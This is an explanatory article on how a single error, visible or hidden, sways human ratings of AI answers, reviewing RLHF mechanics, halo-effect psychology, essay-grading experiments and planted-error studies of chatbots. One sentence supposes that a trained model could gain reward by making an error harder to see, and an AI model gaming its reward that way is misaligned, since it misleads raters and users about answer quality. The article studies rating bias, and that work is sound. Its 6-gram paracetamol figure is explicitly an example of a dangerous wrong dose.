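# How a single visible error shapes a human rater's judgment of an entire AI response

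## How do human ratings train an AI model, and where could one error distort them?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. The large language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. This alone does not make it a helpful assistant, so developers add further training stages, called post-training. In one of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's responses or choose between them. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the kinds of responses people preferred more likely. The people who judge responses, for training or for evaluation, are called raters.

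Raters usually judge a response as a whole. A response might make twenty claims, nineteen of them correct. The rating will be too low if the one mistake makes the rater think less of the correct claims, and too high if the rater misses it. Either way, the inaccurate rating can become training data.

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult may take for a headache. A good answer gives the usual dose, sets a limit of 4 grams in 24 hours, warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. Now suppose two copies of this answer each contain one error. The first misspells "headache" as "headahce" in its opening line. The second gives the daily limit as 6 grams, which could damage the liver and put someone in hospital. Almost everyone will notice the harmless misspelling, but a rater who neither knows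 the limit nor looks it up will miss the wrong dose.

### What a rater sees

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual rating interfaces. Some show the rater one response to score from 1 to 5 or mark with a thumbs up or down. For training data, the rater more often sees two responses to the same prompt side by side and picks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers train mostly on the comparisons and keep the scores as supplementary information.

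A preference label records which of two responses a rater judged better, often with less detail than the rater entered. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, the reward model was trained only on which side won. A rater who slightly prefers the sound paracetamol answer because the other copy has a typo therefore produces the same label as one who strongly prefers it because the other copy could poison someone. Some datasets do keep the degree of preference. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 is a public set of 40,000 comparisons, each recorded on a scale from −3 to 3, though that number still covers the whole response.

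The label also records only that the rater preferred one response to the other, so the preferred response may still be wrong. A rater who compares the two spoiled copies and doesn't notice the dangerous dose will probably choose the copy that contains it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. For evaluation, the raters also gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether it made things up. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when rating for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Any two raters agreed on about 73%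 of comparisons, so more than a quarter of the labels depended on who was rating.

Other studies have raters score separate criteria. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed data in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Agreement was poor to moderate throughout, between 0.31 and 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some raters were also consistently harsher than others. This differs from harshness triggered by an error, because a consistently harsh rater also gives lower scores to answers without errors.

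### From ratings to a trained model

Raters work too slowly to score every response a model produces during training. Developers therefore build a reward model, which learns from preference labels to predict how highly people would rate a response. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on about 33,000 prompts with human rankings. For the last stage, they used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the responses.

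A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those scores to the labels. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the sound paracetamol answer, A, scores 2 and the misspelt copy, B, scores 1. The difference is 1, so the reward model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of raters would choose A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

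Training works backwards from the labels, adjusting the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the sound answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the misspelt one, and larger losses change the scores more. If raters keep choosing the sound answer 73 times in 100, the two scores should settle about 1 apart. Ranking four responses yields 6 labels, one for each pair, and ranking nine yields 36.

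The last stage trains the language model itself. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the InstructGPT work) makes high-scoring responses more likely. An unchecked model may drift into odd text that happens to score well, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Leaving aside a further term that some of their models used, the quantity they maximised was

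r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y|x)/π_start(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, the two π terms are the probabilities that the new and the starting model give to that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

No step in this process records which sentence decided the comparison. The rater compares whole texts, the loss contains one score for each response, and the model receives a single reward after the response has ended. Lambert lists some of what that number reflects: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and even the rater's culture and the design of the screen. Developers could ask raters to mark individual words as good or bad, or to write a critique, but such feedback is harder to collect, and Lambert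 finds that it is rarely used in practice.

The reward model can only learn which features tend to appear in the responses raters prefer. Random mistakes by raters should largely cancel out over thousands of labels, but a bias that most raters share remains, and in the labels it looks the same as a real difference in quality.

### Where human ratings still enter training

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two alternatives. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer, such as by comparing it with a known solution, so no rater needs to read it. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria, and have an AI judge apply them. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human rater. Where no automatic check exists,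 preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of feedback in post-training, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). The paracetamol answer could be judged by either method, because no program can check all of it against a known solution.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a recent example of how developers divide the work. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and passed their skills on to a single general one. It used hidden tests to determine whether a software repair earned a reward, and programs or AI judges to check whether responses followed instructions. For chat, it used a language model that compares two responses as the reward model. This model can judge a pair on several principles one at a time, but NVIDIA used only its overall scores as the reward.

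Human ratings still influence such a system indirectly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a related NVIDIA model, describes a reward model of the same type that the company trained by the HelpSteer3 method. The data for its RLHF stage included human comparisons from Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that human labels also help train and calibrate AI judges. A developer who replaces raters with a judge may therefore keep some of the raters' habits.

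People also still rate responses directly. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its products as a source of user data. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

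### How one error could distort a rating

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression, or of one feature, on judgments of other features. Psychologists were studying it decades before people began rating chatbots, and Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply it to AI evaluation in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*. They argue that people tend to mistake text that is easy to read for text that is true. Raters can therefore judge a fluent answer to be more accurate than it is. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 relied on rating scales vulnerable to this bias to judge whether a model's output was factually correct and complete.

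In the horn effect, the negative version of the halo effect, one bad feature lowers judgments of features it did not affect. For example, a rater who spotted "headahce" might then trust the list of warning symptoms less, even though every word of it is correct.

An error can do this only if the rater notices it. A visible error is one that most raters notice under normal rating conditions, such as the misspelling. A hidden error is one that most raters miss unless they check, such as the 6-gram limit. The detection rate is the share of errors of a given kind that raters notice. It depends on the rater as much as on the error (a pharmacist would probably catch the 6 grams at once), and it is not necessarily higher for more harmful errors.

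An error that a rater notices can lower the rating in two ways. The direct penalty is the points the rater deducts for the error itself. The spillover penalty is the further points lost because the error makes the rater judge the rest of the response more harshly. Suppose a rater gives the error-free answer 6 out of 7 and the misspelt copy 5, but would, if asked, deduct only a quarter of a point for a typo. The direct penalty is then 0.25 and the spillover penalty 0.75. An experimenter can calculate only the total of 1 from the overall scores, so separating the two penalties requires another measurement, such as a separate score for the unchanged list of symptoms.

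A spillover penalty is sometimes reasonable. If carelessly spelt answers do contain more factual errors, a rater with no time to check the facts has some reason to be wary of them. The penalty still makes the rating less accurate when a misspelt answer has its facts right.

How often raters detect an error can matter more than how heavily they penalize it. In the earlier example, 73 raters in 100 choose the sound answer over the misspelt copy, which puts the two scores 1 apart. If only 10% of raters detect the error in the copy with the wrong dose, those ten in 100 choose the sound answer. The other 90 see no difference and split evenly, so the sound answer wins 55 comparisons in 100, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a gap of only 0.2. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will penalize a typo five times as heavily as an overdose. The figures are invented, but this distortion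 can occur without a fault in the formula or a horn effect if raters rarely detect the more serious error.

Anyone who wants to know whether single errors distort ratings therefore has to ask separately whether the rater notices the error, how much the error itself lowers the rating, and whether it lowers the rater's view of the rest of the response. Evidence on one question does not settle the others. If answers with typos score lower overall in an experiment, the typos may have greatly lowered raters' view of the rest or not affected it at all, since raters may simply dislike typos. A finding that raters overlook wrong figures does not show how they treat the errors they do see. The answers to these questions also matter for what the language model learns, since it can gain reward by fixing an error, leaving the passage out, or making the error harder to see.

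## What did research on human judgment find before AI?

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in a paper called "A constant error in psychological ratings". He studied scores that army officers gave aviation cadets for separate qualities, including physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The scores for different qualities were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be.

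An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of Thorndike's figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 cadets, intelligence correlated 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated 0.67 on average with flying, a highly specialized skill. Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Halo effect*. The evenness is suspicious because intelligence presumably has much less to do with physique than with leadership, yet its correlations with the two were close. For three other raters, the correlations with physique were weaker, at 0.31 for intelligence, 0.39 for leadership and 0.28 for character.

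Correlations like these cannot prove that one judgment influenced another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, give two other explanations. People with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. Raters may also differ in taste. If a football player likes hearty, brawny men and a drama student likes witty, lean ones, each rater's scores for personality and looks will correlate even though neither judgment affects the other.

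In an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 Michigan students a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion, and the other half saw him play a cold one who set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

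Students' average liking for him, on an eight-point scale, was 5.48 when he was warm and 3.18 when he was cold. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same appearance irritating. The same was true of his mannerisms. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. The test statistics imply gaps of roughly 0.9 standard deviations for appearance, 0.75 for mannerisms and 0.7 for accent, which are large for psychology.

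The instructor might have smiled more while acting warm, so 34 other students watched the videos without sound. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. This check could not cover his accent, which he might have softened while acting warm.

The students did not realize that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Most of those Nisbett and Wilson asked said it had not. Students who saw him act cold even reversed cause and effect, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A developer will therefore learn little by asking raters whether a typo lowered their opinion of the rest of an answer.

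Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to guess at things they know little about. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgment of things they can assess for themselves, as it did with the instructor's face. Both could occur with the paracetamol answer. A rater who doesn't know the daily limit has to guess whether 4 grams is right, and the typo "headahce" may lead them to guess that it's wrong. A rater who can see that the list of warning symptoms is clear and complete, but scores it lower because of the typo, shows the strong form.

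The experiment is weaker evidence about single errors than its fame suggests. The instructor was cold in nearly every answer he gave for seven minutes, which is much more than one slip. There was no neutral version, so the gap in ratings could come from warmth raising them, coldness lowering them, or both. The appeal of an accent is also a matter of taste, whereas the correctness of a dose is a matter of fact.

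### How much of a measured halo is error?

Much of the later research dealt with ratings of job performance. In a 1981 review called "Ubiquitous halo", the psychologist William Cooper separated true halo, the real correlation between two qualities, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that the rater adds. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, a review of the same problem in consumers' product ratings, notes that some correlation should appear even without a halo effect, and that it is difficult to distinguish this natural correlation from what the rater adds.

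By the early 1990s, some specialists were frustrated with research on halo error. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of halo. Researchers had long assumed that halo error was common, that it was the rater's error and had a true and an illusory part, that it inflated correlations between ratings because a general evaluation influenced specific ones, and that it did harm. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt judged all of these assumptions wrong or problematic and called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

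In the laboratory study *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds had people rate sets of videotapes in which the real correlations between the rated qualities varied widely. The real correlations had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and raters overestimated the real correlations only when those were small. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found no relation between the real correlations and the size of the raters' error.

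Random mistakes can also hide a halo effect, because halo raises the correlation between scores for two qualities and random mistakes lower it. If the qualities truly correlate at 0.5, a rater with a strong halo who also makes many random mistakes might produce scores that correlate at 0.5 and look accurate.

Halo also doesn't seem to be a fixed habit of particular raters. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, checked whether raters who showed a lot of halo on one occasion did so again. When the raters watched different behaviour, the stability was only 0.20 on average, and when they also rated different people, it was 0.18. If raters of AI text are similar, a developer could not remove the problem by dismissing a few halo-prone raters or by applying one fixed correction to each of them, as one might for raters who are always harsh.

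This dispute matters for anyone interpreting AI ratings. If scores for accuracy and coherence rise and fall together, the raters may be confusing the two, or the better models may write answers that are both more accurate and more coherent. Statisticians who study trained essay raters try to separate these explanations by modelling the real differences first, then examining the halo that remains. The dispute weakens Nisbett and Wilson's result much less, because they changed the instructor's manner but kept his face the same. Education researchers had been doing something similar with essays since the 1920s.

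### What do graders do with a misspelt essay?

In the usual experiment, researchers make a clean copy and a flawed copy of one student's essay, with the same content, and give them to different teachers to grade. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined the experiments from 17 papers. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, so −0.5 means the flawed copy scored half a standard deviation lower.

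| What differed between the copies | Experiments | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rather than good handwriting | 9 | −0.76 | −1.30 to +0.07 |
| More grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −1.00 to −0.24 |
| Typed rather than handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | −0.83 to −0.24 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.59 to +0.03 |

For spelling, an effect of −0.38 would move an essay from the middle of the class to about the 35th percentile. If different graders score the clean and misspelt copies, the clean copy should score higher about 61% of the time, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Raters of AI text usually see both answers side by side, so if a typo is the only difference, they will probably choose the clean copy far more often.

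In four of the five spelling experiments and three of the five on grammar, the experimenters told the graders to score the content, which was identical in both copies. A grader who followed that instruction had no reason to deduct marks for the errors themselves, so the loss in these experiments is close to a pure spillover penalty. It was often substantial, such as −0.59 in one experiment that misspelt 3% of the words and −1.00 in one that added 18 grammar errors. Some graders may have ignored the instruction and deliberately deducted marks for the errors, and others may not have read properly. Graham and colleagues describe a 1929 list of possible reactions, in which the grader gives up partway through, or sees the mess at a glance and awards the mark the student seems to deserve.

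The experiment with the most misspellings, 13% of the words in a college essay, found no penalty (+0.03). Neither did one of the handwriting experiments, which also used college essays (+0.07). Across the nine handwriting experiments, the average effect was −1.03 for schoolchildren's essays and −0.39 for college students'. Graham and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that graders may expect messier writing from older students and forgive it. One could as easily have predicted that graders would hold college students to a higher standard.

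Expectations may also explain why typed essays lost marks. Scorers in one study said they expected typed essays to be polished, and gave the writers of handwritten ones the benefit of the doubt. Those studies date from when typed schoolwork was still a novelty. But AI text is always typed and nearly always fluent, so its raters may expect polish and judge errors harshly.

We can't tell from these findings what a single error does. Graham and colleagues point out that no experiment had tested essays with only 1% or 2% of words misspelt, so nobody knew at what error rate the penalty begins. In a 200-word answer about paracetamol, 3% would be six misspellings, while a single misspelling would be only 0.5%.

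Ordinary scoring training did not remove the penalties. In one experiment, after extra training that warned graders about these biases and told them to keep a mental count of the errors, the remaining effect was only −0.03.

### Websites and news articles

Website visitors are more likely to miss mistakes than essay graders, who usually look for them. In *Effect of Presentation Flaws on Users’ Perception of Quality*, Everard and Galletta (2003) built eight versions of a fictitious online store, with every combination of three kinds of flaw: errors (typographical, grammatical and factual), poor visual style, and missing parts such as images that failed to load. They had 160 students look up information on the site and then rate it, with 20 students assigned to each version.

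Students who noticed the errors on the flawed site rated its quality 1.73 on average. Those who saw the same errors but missed them rated it 3.67, no worse than the 3.40 from students who saw an error-free site and thought it was error-free. Everard and Galletta conclude that a flaw lowers the rating only if people perceive it. This supports the distinction between visible and hidden errors, but the difference in scores makes it look larger than it is, because the experimenters controlled who saw errors but not who noticed them. A student who disliked the site for other reasons may have been readier to say that it contained mistakes, which would itself be a horn effect. Some students did report errors on the error-free site, and they rated it only 2.13.

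*How Presentation Flaws Affect Perceived Site Quality, Trust, and Intention to Purchase* (Everard and Galletta, 2005) describes a larger version of the study, with 272 students, that reached the same conclusion. Each additional flaw also seemed to matter less than the one before, so the first may do the most harm.

Other results fit that pattern less neatly. Witchel et al. (2020) found that misspellings and odd capital letters independently lowered trust in online health information, and that together they had a medium-sized effect. Appelman and Schmierbach (2018) found that grammatical errors can make a news story seem worse and less credible, but according to NewsLab's *How grammatical errors affect perceptions of news articles*, the result depended on the number of mistakes. In a newspaper column, *Sweat the Small Stuff*, a colleague of Schmierbach's describes some of the stories in the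 study as riddled with errors. *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (2017) found that the influence of such errors on credibility was "not so straightforward".

Fred Vultee ran an experiment with real news articles rather than planted mistakes. He copy-edited eight badly edited articles and showed 119 students four edited and four unedited ones. According to the American Press Institute's *The value of copy editing*, readers could tell the difference, and it affected what they thought of the news and whether they would pay for it. But Vultee had also made the articles clearer and better organized, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from fixing errors.

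Bleske-Rechek, Paulich and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate Hire or Immediate Rejection?*, gave adults a job applicant's cover letter with zero, two or four grammar errors per 100 words. The errors lowered ratings of the applicant's employability and character as well as of the writing. These readers were judging a person, and someone who sends out a careless application may well be careless at work. It is less clear what a rater should infer from a typo about the facts in an AI model's answer.

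Some of these losses may have another explanation. *Grammar and cognitive processing of news articles*, a master's thesis, found that grammatical errors in news stories were associated with more mental effort, poorer memory of the content, and lower credibility. A rater who has to work harder and takes in less may score the content lower without having formed a bad impression of the author.

### Why can one flaw outweigh several merits?

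Psychologists offer two general explanations that don't depend on a halo effect. One is negativity bias, the tendency of bad information to count for more than equally good information. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman reviewed the evidence in "Negativity bias, negativity dominance, and contagion" (2001). In their best-known example, contact with a cockroach ruins a delicious meal, but no amount of contact with good food makes a plate of cockroaches appetizing. They argue that people often judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts. For the other explanation, Everard and Galletta cite the psychologist Susan Fiske, who similarly found that negative and extreme traits carry extra weight and attributed this to their rarity. If Fiske is right, a misspelling might weigh more in AI text, where misspellings are unusual, than in a schoolchild's essay.

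The other explanation is that people use a rule in which merits cannot make up for a failure. Hillel Einhorn described such rules in "The use of nonlinear, noncompensatory models in decision making" (1970). Under a conjunctive rule, an option fails if it falls below the minimum on any criterion, however good it is on the others. Einhorn approximated this with a product, y = x₁^b₁ · x₂^b₂ · …, where each x is the score on one criterion and each b is its importance. Because the scores are multiplied, a single score near zero brings the product towards zero.

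Suppose a rater gives an answer 6 out of 7 for accuracy, 6 for completeness and 2 for spelling. The writer then improves the content, raising accuracy and completeness to 7, but leaves the spelling unchanged.

| How the rater combines the scores | 6, 6, 2 | 7, 7, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Average in which a bad score counts three times | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Any score below 3 fails the answer | Fail | Fail |

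Better content still raises the rating under negativity bias, though less than it would under a plain average, whereas under the conjunctive rule it has no effect until the spelling score reaches 3. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart by improving the parts of a flawed answer without the error and checking whether the rating rises.

In every row, the rater's opinion of the accuracy is unchanged. The severe overall score comes from how the rater combines the criteria, so it is a large direct penalty with no spillover. Separate scores are needed to distinguish this from a horn effect, which could produce the same overall score. If the bad spelling made accuracy and completeness each look like a 4.4, the plain average would also be 3.6.

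### Does it matter who made the mistake?

People may judge a machine's errors differently from a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this in "Algorithm aversion" (2015). They offered people money for accurate forecasts of such things as how well MBA students would do. Before the paid forecasts, people chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human, either themselves or someone else. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Seeing a human's errors had much less effect on whether people chose the human.

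This suggests that raters might be harsher on an AI answer than on the same answer from a person, but the comparison is loose. The participants saw a series of forecasts and then chose whether to rely on a model or a person. A rater scores one text and often doesn't know which model wrote it. Dietvorst and colleagues also studied simple numerical models, years before millions of people were used to talking to chatbots and noticing their mistakes.

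The effect of a flaw also seems to depend on whom people blame for it. In Everard and McCoy's *Effect of Presentation Flaw Attribution on Website Quality, Trust, and Abandonment*, people who blamed a website's flaw on the store rated the store's quality lower than people who blamed their internet provider, although the flaw reduced trust in both cases. A typo in an AI response is like the first case, because the rater can only blame the model.

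One famous experiment, however, found that a blunder can make someone more likeable. Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd (1966) played students a tape of someone trying out for a quiz team. The candidate got 92% of the questions right on some tapes and 30% on others, and on half of the tapes he also spilled coffee over himself. The spill made the high-scoring candidate more likeable and the low-scoring one less so, which is now called the pratfall effect. Aronson and colleagues suggested that a blunder makes an impressive person seem more human.

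There is little reason to expect a wrong dose to make raters like an AI model more. The students rated how much they liked the candidate, while raters judge the quality of a piece of work. Spilling coffee was also unrelated to the candidate's task of answering quiz questions. A factual error in an AI response is more like a wrong quiz answer, and the candidate who gave more wrong answers was less popular, with or without the spill.

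## How much does one error lower the rating of an AI output?

Hardly any studies have compared ratings of clean and flawed copies of a chatbot's answer, as the essay-grading experiments did with essays. The closest is a 2023 experiment, but most of its flawed answers contained several errors. The other evidence comes from studies with different aims, so each measures something slightly different from how much one error lowers a rating.

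### Planted errors in chatbot answers

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. Six answers were about 100 words long: one correct, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six had the same features in about 50 words. A minor error was usually an invented name or a wrong number, and a major one was a false fact or bad advice. GPT-4 sometimes left out the requested mistakes, so Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited where necessary.

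The crowd raters were 377 paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They saw two answers side by side, without knowing which versions they were seeing, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They made 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pair of versions for every question in both orders. Twenty other raters judged 200 of the same pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts because each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, served as AI judges.

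Wu and Aji scored the versions with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. Each version starts on 1000 points, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner, more of them when the result is a surprise. If versions A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win, counting a tie as half a win, is

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo scale uses the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, and 174 Elo points equal a gap of 1 between two reward scores. Among crowd raters, the correct long answer reached 1091 points, and the long answer with one minor factual error reached 1074. The 17-point gap means the correct answer should win about 52 of 100 comparisons between the two, compared with 50 if the error made no difference.

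The table shows how many points each flawed version lost against the correct 100-word answer. The figure in brackets is how often the correct answer should win.

| What was wrong | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 (52%) | 25 (54%) | 67 (60%) | 55 (58%) |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 (58%) | 138 (69%) | 276 (83%) | 138 (69%) |
| About three major factual errors | 66 (59%) | 270 (83%) | 621 (97%) | 341 (88%) |
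| Spelling mistakes | 50 (57%) | 24 (53%) | 269 (82%) | 194 (75%) |
| Bad grammar | 76 (61%) | 54 (58%) | 711 (98%) | 416 (92%) |
| Correct, but half as long | 121 (67%) | 133 (68%) | 386 (90%) | 268 (82%) |

Only the first row is about a single error, and the crowd's 17-point drop there may not reflect a real loss. Among the 50-word answers, the crowd rated the version with one minor error 32 points *above* the correct one. The ratings were published without margins of error, but each version took part in 880 of the crowd's comparisons. By a rough calculation, if each comparison were a coin toss, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two versions by about 16 points.

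The figures in the experts' column are much less reliable, because each version took part in only about 33 of their comparisons. For that number, the same calculation gives about 85 points. Wu and Aji thought 33 was enough because the US Chess Federation considers 25 games sufficient to assess a player. Only the 270-point loss for major factual errors is much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

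Experts and crowd workers also differ most on that loss. The experts penalized major factual errors five times as heavily as bad grammar in the long answers, but only slightly more heavily in the short ones (197 points against 174). The crowd penalized the two about equally, even though the major errors were not subtle. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers seldom check facts unless an error is glaring. Some workers may not have read closely. They had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and their choices matched the experts' barely more often than chance (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Careless choices shrink every loss in the crowd's column, so the order of the losses is more informative than their size.

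The AI judges' losses are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. An Elo gap reflects how consistently a judge prefers one version, not how strongly. A judge that always detects bad grammar but penalizes it only slightly will still choose the grammatical version every time. Newer models have long since replaced both judges, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The rows for language errors also can't be compared fairly with the first row, because GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch and the versions differ in content as well as in errors. In the sample answers about stress, only the misspelt one recommends deep breathing and a hobby. That answer also has at least three misspelt words and several grammar mistakes in 48 words, so it is a poor stand-in for a polished answer with one typo.

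Even so, these choices would make odd training data. A reward model that fitted the crowd's ratings exactly would score the answer with bad grammar 0.44 below the correct one, but the answer with a wrong fact only 0.10 below. It would score the correct but short answer 0.70 below, which is worse than a long answer with three major errors. Wu and Aji therefore propose rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

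### Errors in real conversations

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), examined naturally occurring errors in about 5,200 pairs of answers that visitors to Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, had voted on. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, listed each answer's factual, mathematical and coding errors and any contradictions, and graded each as minor, moderate or severe by how much it affected the answer's correctness. It also scored the answers on qualities such as clarity and politeness. These qualities, the three grades of error and the answer's length, which a program measured, made up 29 properties in total.

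Li and colleagues then estimated how much each property influenced the votes, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Each φ is +1 if A is better on that property, −1 if it is worse and 0 if the two are equal. Each α is the property's weight, and σ, the Bradley-Terry curve again, turns the sum into a probability. If A is better on one property and equal on the other 28, its chance of winning is σ of that property's α. The study also collected preferences from 32 language models and analysed them the same way.

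| A has fewer errors of this kind, all else equal | Visitors choose A | GPT-4-Turbo chooses A | Highest figure among the 31 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |

Minor errors made no difference to visitors' votes. Moderate errors had about the same effect as the single minor error had on Wu and Aji's crowd, since 52.5% corresponds to 17 Elo points. The figure for severe errors corresponds to 91 points, more than the crowd took off for any of the planted errors. These are averages over many kinds of request. When people asked for advice, as in the paracetamol example, rich information, length and good formatting swayed them most. Fewer minor errors and admitting limits were among the three properties they valued least.

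The true effect on visitors may be larger. When four members of the team checked GPT-4-Turbo's error labels, they agreed with 85% of them, and wrong labels tend to pull estimates like these towards 50%. The statistical method also pulls them towards 50%, because it starts from the assumption that each property has little influence. GPT-4-Turbo's own 76.2% could be too high, however, because the same model found the errors and judged the answers. If it missed an error when judging, it may well have missed it when listing errors too. The estimates also compare an answer with fewer errors to one with more, so the difference could be one error or five.

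### Mistakes in plain view

*Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions* (2020) examines errors that most raters can easily check against a photograph. Van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues wrote Chinese descriptions of seven photographs, such as "A man in a yellow shirt plays tennis on the tennis court", and changed a single character in each to make one detail wrong. For example, they changed the man to a woman or a boy, the shirt to a coat, or yellow to purple. Sixty-one volunteers saw the picture, the correct description and the wrong one, and rated the wrong one from 0 to 100.

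In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 25 Chinese students. The students knew they were rating an AI system's output but not that every description contained an error, and they saw the picture without the correct description. The researchers gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

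| Wrong detail | People, 2020 | People, 2025 | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of clothing | 46 | 53 | 59 | 35 |
| Age | 51 | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Colour of clothing | 37 | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Gender | 41 | 25 | 37 | 25 |

A one-character mistake could therefore leave a description with a score of 53 or 25. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expected a wrong colour to matter less than a wrong garment, but found the reverse. They suggest that people see a wrong colour immediately, while a wrong gender provokes a reaction because gender matters socially. The students also judged these two kinds of error faster than the others. The two groups disagreed about how bad a wrong gender was, perhaps because one worked in a laboratory and the other online, or because only the online group saw the correct description beside the wrong one. In a master's thesis, *Gradations of error severity in Automatic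 Image Descriptions in English*, Heracleous (2022) also found that severity depended on the type of error, this time with English speakers.

Neither of the Chinese experiments had people rate a correct description, so we can only estimate how much each error lowered the score. A correct description would presumably score at least as well as one with the mildest error, which got 53 from the students, and it could not score more than 100. A wrong gender therefore lowered the score by 28 to 75 points. Even 28 points is a large drop, but these descriptions were only one sentence long, and getting the person wrong spoils much more of a single sentence than a wrong number does of a 200-word answer.

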